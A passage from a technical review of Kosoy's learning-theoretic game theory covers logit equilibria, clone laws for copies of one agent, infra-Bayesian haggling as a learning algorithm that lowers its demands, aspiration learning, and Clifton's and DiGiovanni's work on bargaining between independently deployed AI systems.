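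Kosoy applies this to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with simple strategies, each consisting of an opening move and a reply to each of the opponent's possible last moves. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to always defect, and also for both to play tit-for-tat. Kosoy proposes choosing λ much larger than 1 − γ but much smaller than 1. Players then notice a difference that lasts for the whole game, which adds up to the order of 1/(1 − γ), but barely notice losing a point in a single round.

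With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.03, the totals are as follows.

| Own strategy | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-defect** | 1000 | 1002 | 3000 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 999 | 2000 | 2000 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 0 | 2000 | 2000 |

Suppose only always-defect and tit-for-tat are available. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat loses only one point, in the first round. At λ = 0.03, a one-point gap changes the odds by only 3%, so the soft reply is to play both almost equally. But against an even mix of the two, tit-for-tat averages 1499.5 points and always-defect 1001. This lead of about 498 points makes the soft reply favour tit-for-tat by a factor of about e^15, or three million. Mutual defection therefore cannot be a logit equilibrium here. In the only logit equilibrium, both players almost always choose tit-for-tat.

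Kosoy conjectures more generally that in any repeated game where the strategies are finite-state machines with enough states, every logit equilibrium approaches Pareto efficiency as γ approaches 1 with λ in the intermediate range. If so, superrational behaviour would in some situations follow from classical game theory with slightly imprecise players.

In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) had already used the same rule, under the name "thermodynamic equilibrium", for games between programs that can read each other's code. Two programs that always defect form a Nash equilibrium, but it is fragile, because other programs do just as well against a defector and better against all other opponents. An older refinement, trembling-hand equilibrium, requires only that strategies remain optimal under some pattern of small mistakes, and that pattern can be chosen to support a bad equilibrium.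 The softmax rule prevents this by making mistakes rarer the more they lower a player's payoff.

It was not enough by itself, though. A program can cooperate with probability p if the other program begins with the same code, and defect otherwise. In Kosoy's analysis, two such programs are stable for every p above 0. At p = 0.1 they average 1.1 points each, whereas full cooperation would give them 2 each. To exclude them, Kosoy limited the programs to a fixed number of levels of threats about threats, and left open whether the resulting equilibria are always Pareto-efficient. Finite-state machines observe only moves, so they can't compare code, but nobody has proved that they can't get stuck in a similar arrangement.

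The two-strategy argument has a more immediate problem because it leaves out always-cooperate, one of the simple strategies Kosoy allows. Kosoy's report does not include the following check. Against tit-for-tat, always-cooperate does exactly as well as tit-for-tat itself, so a soft reply plays both equally. But against an even mix of those two, always-defect averages 2001 and tit-for-tat averages 2000. A soft reply to that mix plays always-defect with a probability of about a third, so the two-strategy calculation does not establish a general result.

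The conjecture still holds with the third strategy added. Solving the equations for all three strategies gives exactly one logit equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture: about 56% tit-for-tat, 43% always-cooperate and just under 1% always-defect. The players average about 1.99 points a round, and the share of defection shrinks further in Kosoy's limit. But players do not find this equilibrium by repeatedly replying to each other's current mixture. From an even mix of always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, they move to roughly a third of each strategy, then to half tit-for-tat and half always-defect, then to nearly pure tit-for-tat, and then back to the even mix.

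*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) studies this kind of instability in other games, including auctions and the centipede game. In its model, λ rises with experience, and the barrier to learning is the highest accuracy up to which the adjustment process stays stable. Players who become more accurate only while their play remains stable might never reach the range of λ that Kosoy's conjecture covers. A proof that all logit equilibria are efficient would not show that learners reach one.

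### Copies of one agent

Suppose two copies of an agent play a symmetric game repeatedly, either without randomness or with a shared random source. They run the same code and see the same things, so they always make the same move, and each discovers that the other mirrors it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating then always earns 2 and defecting 1, so even a simple learner ends up cooperating.

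In the meeting game, the copies have different roles. Each copy observes its own role and payoffs, so identical code can produce different behaviour. Kosoy models this with a hypothesis called the clone law. Under the clone law, what happens depends on the agent's whole policy, rather than just the actions it takes as in an ordinary environment, because the other player does whatever the agent would have done in the other role. Newcomb's problem, familiar from philosophy, also involves such an environment. In it, a predictor fills a box with money only if it foresees that the player will leave a second box alone.

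Infra-Bayesian theory can express this by making Murphy the predictor. Murphy first predicts how the agent would behave in every role. A lottery then assigns the agent's role, and Murphy plays the other roles according to the prediction. In the usual construction, an exposed error counts as the best possible outcome for the agent, so Murphy avoids errors. The prediction has to come before the lottery so that a mistake about either role may be exposed. If Murphy already knew that the agent would be the friend who prefers pub A, it could predict arbitrarily bad behaviour from the copy who prefers B, because the agent would never be observed in that role.

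Under the clone law, the best policy maximises the average payoff across all roles, weighted by the prior probability of each role. Let p be the probability of being the friend who prefers A. If both copies always go to A, the average is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If both always go to B, it is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. At p = 0.51, the copies therefore go to A every night, and the friend who prefers B gets 1 forever. At p = 0.49 the reverse happens, and at p = 0.5 taking turns is as good as either. The outcome is on the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes, but the prior determines which point on it is reached. Kosoy suggests reading the prior as a notion of fairness.

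An agent cannot correct that prior through experience, because it cannot learn from its observations how likely it was to have had the other role. Two clone laws that differ only in these probabilities therefore usually can't belong to the same learnable hypothesis class. In the patient limit, a prior that mixes several such laws acts like a single clone law with averaged probabilities, if every role is possible under each law.

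A harder obstacle is that no model with finitely many states can represent a clone law. The state would have to record Murphy's prediction of the whole relevant part of the agent's policy. In a two-player game with two actions each, there are 64 possible histories before the fourth round, so a rule for that round alone can take 2^64 forms. The number grows with the length of the game. Bounds for learning problems with finitely many states therefore do not apply. Kosoy leaves open the problem of finding natural hypothesis classes that contain clone laws and have efficient learning algorithms.

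Real agents are rarely exact copies. Kosoy suggests handling different goals by having each agent read a description of its utility function when it starts up, so that one policy covers all the goals the agent might have had. Different priors are harder to handle because they make the policies themselves differ. The theory lacks a theorem showing that agents with similar priors have similar policies and that, if they also know how similar they are, they play close to Pareto-efficiently. Kosoy suggests starting with a single fixed game where the agent is uncertain about its role, the payoffs and how far its opponents differ from it.

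The idea already works in the special case where the game has a single Pareto-efficient outcome and the agents may disagree about the size of the payoffs but not about their order. If one agent always plays for that outcome, the others are guaranteed to do so too, at any finite distance between them. Aumann and Sorin (1989) give a game of this kind, in which the players get 2 each if they match on one option, 1 each if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. They point out that getting 1 each is also a classical equilibrium, so similarity would rule out an inefficient outcome that equilibrium alone allows. The special case does not cover the meeting game, where meeting at either pub is efficient, or the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has three Pareto-efficient outcomes. These include the outcomes where one player exploits the other, because nothing can help the victim without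 lowering the defector's payoff.

### What a final theory might look like

In 2023, Kosoy saw three possible relations between deriving classical game theory from learning and developing a theory of superrationality. The theory of superrationality may have to build on a learning-theoretic version of classical game theory, and this possibility motivates the work on logit equilibria. The two theories may instead be partly or largely independent. Or it may be unreasonable to try to derive classical game theory from learning, in which case population games would no longer serve a purpose, but the work on copies still would.

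Kosoy later proposed a broader classification into five possible worlds, modelled on Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds of complexity theory.

| World | What would be true | Consequence for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Nihiland** | Not even single agents have a coherent theory. | The alignment problem may not be well posed. |
| **Discordia** | Single agents have a coherent theory, but interacting agents do not. | No principled method exists for serving several users, and perhaps none for handling uncertainty about one user's values. |
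| **Linguistica** | Agents fall into types, and strong guarantees hold only within a type. | An AI has to learn the human type, or its designers have to specify it. |
| **Economica** | One theory covers all agents, but some of its principles make sense only for interacting agents. | Designers probably have to work out the multi-agent theory, or at least forgo large gains from cooperation without it. |
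| **Harmonia** | Any sufficiently rational agent automatically has strong guarantees with others. | Multi-agent theory still helps with several users and uncertain values, but good behaviour needs no special ingredient. |

Kosoy thinks Nihiland is quite unlikely. Discordia, where even very sophisticated agents would often end up in destructive conflicts, is conceivable because researchers understand interacting agents much less well than solitary ones. Reflective oracles are an example of Linguistica, and each choice of oracle defines a type.

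The world is Linguistica if a small difference between agents destroys most of the guarantee, and Economica if the guarantee weakens gradually as agents become more different. Kosoy's model for the gradual case is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bargaining rule, under which an agent accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness then lose only a little. The missing theorem about inexact copies would be evidence that the guarantee weakens gradually, at least among agents of similar design.

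## Can learners reach cooperation by gradually lowering their demands?

Copies of one agent can cooperate because each acts as the other does. Agents with different code and priors need another way to agree, and one possibility is bargaining. Each starts by expecting a lot, then settles for less when it finds that the other will not provide it. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes a learning algorithm that behaves this way in repeated games. A scholar in MATS, a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, posted it in May 2024 under the name hannagabor, expanding a draft by Kosoy.

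The algorithm, which has no explicit rules for bargaining, is a form of upper confidence bound learning, a standard method in which the learner acts on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with its experience.

### The algorithm

Each agent knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the other player's. It has a finite list of hypotheses about how the other player might behave, and a prior over them. The value of a hypothesis is the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The agent then repeats five steps:

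1. Discard every hypothesis that contradicts what it has seen.
2. Among the rest, find the hypotheses with the highest value.
3. Pick one of these at random, weighted by the prior.
4. Work out the best policy under that hypothesis.
5. Follow the policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

The agents don't need the same list or the same prior.

Each hypothesis is a small finite-state machine. For every state and every action of the agent, it lists the moves the other player might make and the state that comes next. Where it lists several moves, Murphy chooses among them. "My opponent plays tit-for-tat" needs only two states, because tit-for-tat depends only on the agent's last move. The lists contain no probabilities, so a single unlisted move refutes a hypothesis, and no specific hypothesis can describe a player who defects at random one time in ten. The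 closest one describes a player who defects in exactly every tenth round.

Every agent also has a fallback hypothesis under which the other player may do anything at any time. No observation can refute it, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. The value of this hypothesis is the maximin payoff without lotteries, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the meeting game it is 0 instead of 2/3, because this version of the theory doesn't let the agent randomize in a way that Murphy cannot predict.

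An agent that tries its most optimistic hypotheses first will make many mistakes, so the mistakes have to be reversible. The post requires that from any state of a hypothesis, some policy leads back to the starting state. The Grim strategy violates this requirement because it never forgives a defection. An agent that first assumes its opponent always cooperates will defect before it considers that the opponent might be Grim. Weaker conditions than full reversibility would also be enough, but some such condition is necessary.

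### What the post proves

The main proposition is about a single agent. If a hypothesis on the agent's list is true, the agent earns at least that hypothesis's value as γ approaches 1. For example, it earns at least 2 a round against tit-for-tat.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent never discards a true hypothesis. Whatever hypothesis it is currently following must therefore have a value at least as high. That hypothesis may be false, but until an observation refutes it, the agent earns roughly its value. To see this, follow the play through the hypothesis's states. Each time play returns to an earlier state, it completes a loop. If the average reward in a loop were well below the hypothesis's value, Murphy could repeat that loop forever, and the policy would not guarantee the value after all. Only the steps outside the loops can cost the agent more, and their number is limited.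 The total shortfall is at most

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 3\,|H|\,N^2R,$$

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the largest difference between two rewards.

The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but slowly. With 100 hypotheses of up to ten states each and R = 3, the bound is 90,000 × (1 − γ), so the agent has to look about 900,000 rounds ahead to bring it below 0.1. A second proposition extends the guarantee to the infinite class of all such hypotheses by letting more patient agents consider longer lists of hypotheses.

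When two of these agents meet, each can change its policy only a finite number of times. After that, both follow fixed policies on finite machines, so their joint play must eventually repeat. The post calls this a stable cycle. The proposition doesn't determine which cycle they reach. Two agents that have both retreated to the fallback in the Prisoner's Dilemma will defect forever, which is consistent with the proposition.

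### Passwords

The post's argument that agents reach a good cycle starts with games that have a single Pareto-efficient outcome, such as the stag hunt. Two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, and either can catch a less valuable rabbit alone. Both do best by hunting the stag, but each has to expect the other to join in.

In the post, agents have "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play rabbit, stag, rabbit, the other player will then hunt the stag for as long as I do". No such password exists, so an agent that tries one usually finds the hypothesis refuted. But when both agents happen to finish their passwords in the same round, even different ones, both start hunting the stag. Each sees what it expected, so neither has a reason to stop. The passwords work as random delays, and the agents keep trying new ones until they finish at the same time.

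The post conjectures that agents using this algorithm converge to the efficient outcome with probability approaching 1 as they consider larger machines. This requires password hypotheses to keep at least a fixed share of each agent's prior and the passwords to vary enough in length. The argument is that two agents working through the passwords should coincide long before they run out, because there are far more passwords than combinations of positions the agents can be in. With two actions, for example, there are about two million passwords of up to 20 moves but only about 400 combinations of positions.

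This argument is plausible, but it treats the agents' timing as a random walk. Each agent's moves actually determine when the other's hypotheses fail, and a proof would have to account for that dependence.

### From demanding 3 to a stable cycle

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents want different outcomes and bargain by lowering their demands. An agent's demand is the value of the hypothesis it is currently following. The hypothesis "my opponent always cooperates" has the highest possible value, 3, and is very simple, so both agents start with it and defect. Each sees the other defect and discards the hypothesis.

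They next try other hypotheses worth 3, and then slightly less ambitious ones, such as "if I cooperate in every tenth round, my opponent will always cooperate", which is worth 2.9. These fail too, because the two agents' demands are incompatible. If one player averages 2.5, for example, the other can average at most 1. The agents can stop only when some pattern of play gives both of them what they demand.

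Where they stop depends on how quickly each one's demands fall, and so on their priors:

| Agents' priors | Likely stable cycle | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses | Agent 1 always cooperates; agent 2 sometimes defects, say every fifth round | 1.6, 2.2 |
| Agent 1 has far fewer ambitious hypotheses | Usually both defect | 1, 1 |
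| The same, but less likely | Agent 1 always cooperates; agent 2 defects every second round | 1, 2.5 |

A small difference in priors leads to an efficient but unequal result. With a large difference, agent 1's demand falls to 1 while agent 2 still demands much more. Agent 1 then probably settles on the fallback, which is simple and irrefutable, and defects from then on. Agent 2 has to give up its ambitious hypotheses one by one and also ends up with 1, having lost the chance of mutual cooperation by lowering its demand too slowly.

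Even agents with compatible demands might fail to settle. They may have accidentally refuted the password hypotheses they now need, and if the efficient pattern is a cycle, they have to enter it at the same point. The post suggests loosening the password hypotheses so they tolerate small deviations that don't change their value.

For two-player games, the post conjectures that the stable cycle is either close to Pareto-efficient or leaves one player with the maximin payoff while the other plays a best reply. It predicts an efficient result in the meeting game. Both friends start by demanding 2, and equally ambitious friends would settle for 1.5 each by taking turns. If one friend's demands fall faster, the two might spend three nights in four at the other's favourite pub, so that the first friend averages 1.25 and the other 1.75.

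A prior that favours simple hypotheses also makes simple agreements more likely. This might explain Schelling points, which are solutions that people choose because they stand out. In the post's example, three people win a prize if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order, and most people choose ABC.

### Coalitions of three or more

With more than two players, some can reach an agreement that leaves the others out. In the post's cake-splitting game, each of three players names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 of the cake each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3.

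Optimistic learners all begin by demanding 5/12. Eventually two of them name each other, get the payoff they expected, and keep naming each other forever, which leaves the third with nothing. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, because any change would hurt the pair. But before the pair forms, a player equally likely to end up in any position has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 5/12, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 each would have received if nobody had looked for a partner.

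The outcome can also be inefficient. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing, whatever Charlie asks for. Any other combination of requests gives everyone nothing. The players all start at 3 and lower their requests at about the same rate, so Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop before Charlie gets down to 1. They receive (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for all three.

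The post generalises this into a new solution concept, which Kosoy calls haggling equilibrium. A coalition forms when its members can guarantee the payoffs they currently demand, whatever outsiders do. It then locks in its strategy, the remaining players adapt to it, and further coalitions form among them until everyone belongs to one. In equilibrium, no rival coalition would have formed instead of an actual one.

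A coalition's guarantees depend on whether it can keep its randomness secret. These agents follow deterministic cycles, which outsiders can learn to anticipate, so the post uses a stricter definition under which outsiders may coordinate their moves with the coalition's. More sophisticated learners might be able to hide their plans with cryptography.

### Older learners with falling aspirations

Economists and computer scientists had already studied learners that settle for less over time. In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), each of two players has an aspiration level, the payoff that player hopes to get. A player whose payoff falls short of it may switch actions, and the aspiration slowly adjusts to past payoffs, with occasional random shocks. If the adjustment is slow enough and the shocks are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time in games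 including the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) adapted the method to more actions and explicitly treated it as a form of bargaining.

*Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) studies an especially simple version. Each player repeats its last action if the payoff r met its aspiration α, and otherwise picks an action at random. It then updates its aspiration to λα + (1 − λ)r, where λ is close to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, once both aspirations are between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. If aspirations change slowly, they stay in this range long enough for both players to cooperate by chance, and the players then keep cooperating.

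Crandall and Goodrich showed that every two-player matrix game has a range of aspirations from which slow learners are likely to reach a nearly efficient outcome. With more players, a subset may satisfy one another and stop searching, much like the coalitions in haggling. This seems to be uncommon in random games. Of the games with three players, two actions and only two possible payoffs, 2.62% had no suitable range of aspirations, compared with 0.38% when there were ten possible payoffs. They found no such cases in games with four or more actions.

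The simple rule has a weakness that they call pumping. An opponent can raise the learner's aspiration with a few generous payoffs. The learner then becomes dissatisfied with its safe action and starts experimenting, and the opponent exploits the experiments. Their improved algorithm provably secures the maximin payoff without lotteries. A haggling agent avoids pumping because it never restores a discarded hypothesis, so its demands can only fall. The drawback is that it won't raise them if the other player later becomes more generous.

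Hagglers can also learn agreements that the simple aspiration rule cannot reach, such as alternating between pubs. Two players who each repeat a satisfactory action will settle on one pub. A haggler's guarantee also rises with the value of its true hypotheses, while Crandall and Goodrich prove only a maximin guarantee against arbitrary opponents.

The older work has gone further on convergence. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011) extended results on efficient outcomes to coordination games with many players and actions. But both approaches have had trouble with randomness. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), earlier research on aspiration-based learning had not investigated noisy payoffs. The haggling algorithm doesn't yet allow probabilistic hypotheses.

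### Would separately built agents agree?

Haggling tolerates different priors, but the Prisoner's Dilemma example shows that large differences can ruin the result. Clifton (2020) argues in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that such differences are a serious danger when several developers deploy AI systems independently.

Clifton's first concern is equilibrium selection. Suppose two teams each train a population of agents until the agents treat one another fairly. The two populations may have settled on different equilibria that reflect different ideas of fairness, and agents from one may do disastrously against agents from the other. Haggling partly solves this, because a haggler that expects one equilibrium and meets another will revise its demands. But this only works if the agents are still learning when they meet and can tolerate many failed rounds.

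The second concern is prior selection. Suppose a threatener demands resources from a target. The target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carried out the threat, so it should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener is really committed. A committed threatener will make the threat if it believes the target puts this chance at 20%. But if the target actually puts it at 5%, it will refuse, and both will get their worst outcome. With a shared prior, a committed threatener makes the threat only when the target will give in.

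Haggling doesn't solve this problem. Its agents don't need a shared prior about each other's payoffs, but they learn by having their expectations refuted, and here it would take the disaster itself to refute them. The requirement that mistakes be reversible excludes such cases. Clifton proposes that developers coordinate in advance, at least on the bargaining procedures and priors their agents will use in high-stakes encounters.

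In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni questions whether equilibrium is a useful idea here. He considers AI systems that bargain by committing to programs, which can respond to each other's content. Bob could try to avoid conflict by reading Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can include a clause that demands more if he does, since someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking. Nash equilibrium assumes that each player responds optimally to what the other actually does, but these players have a reason to avoid finding that out.

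DiGiovanni argues that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because past behaviour may be a poor guide to an unprecedented bargain with much higher stakes. DiGiovanni recommends asking what the agents would plausibly believe about each other and how they would act on those beliefs.

Haggling largely follows this advice, since it starts with an algorithm and its beliefs, most of which are wrong, and derives the outcome from them. But DiGiovanni's argument also applies to programs that lower their demands when they detect a conflict, as a haggler does. Suppose Bob commits to cooperating in 11 rounds out of 20 as long as Alice always cooperates, and to defecting whenever she does not. If Alice haggles and one of her hypotheses describes this policy, she will eventually accept 1.1 a round while Bob gets 2.45. Her guarantee holds, since 1.1 is the most she can get from such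 an opponent, but it gives Bob a reason to be stubborn.

Bob's developers have a similar reason to give him a more ambitious prior, up to the point where both agents risk ending with 1. Choosing a prior is therefore itself a game between the developers, and nobody has shown that both would want to deploy hagglers whose priors are similar enough for them to cooperate.

### Kosoy's assessment

Kosoy later reviewed *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, noting that the review was hardly impartial because the post grew out of Kosoy's own work. The review describes haggling equilibrium as new and possibly important. Unlike Nash equilibrium in repeated games, it is usually, but not always, efficient with two players. Every two-player game has at least one Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium, but Kosoy does not know whether this is true with more players.

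The review is more cautious about convergence. The argument that learners reach these equilibria is informal, and Kosoy says there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". The post's conjectures leave conditions such as "varying enough" undefined.

Kosoy sees two ways to complete the idea. The first is to treat convergence to haggling equilibrium as a requirement in itself and look for algorithms that meet it with reasonable amounts of data and computation. This would fit Economica, the world where multi-agent behaviour needs its own principles. The second is to prove that convergence follows from requirements that already make sense for a single agent, such as strong regret bounds and perhaps something more. This would fit Harmonia, the world where good behaviour towards others follows from rationality. The second way would need a more general condition in place of optimism, which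 the current argument relies on but regret bounds alone do not require.

In either case, Kosoy hopes to combine the result with formal computational realism, a broader theory of single agents, so that it also covers single-round games between agents that can read each other's code. That would bring the result closer to the situation DiGiovanni describes.

The post also lists several smaller problems. Each γ currently has its own policy. A single policy for all of them would have to keep adding hypotheses over time, so even cooperating agents would occasionally break their agreement to test whether they could get more. The hope is that they would settle down again using new, longer passwords. In population games, where each round brings a new opponent, agents cannot lock in an agreement, and the post suggests hypotheses in which a gradually growing share of the population cooperates.
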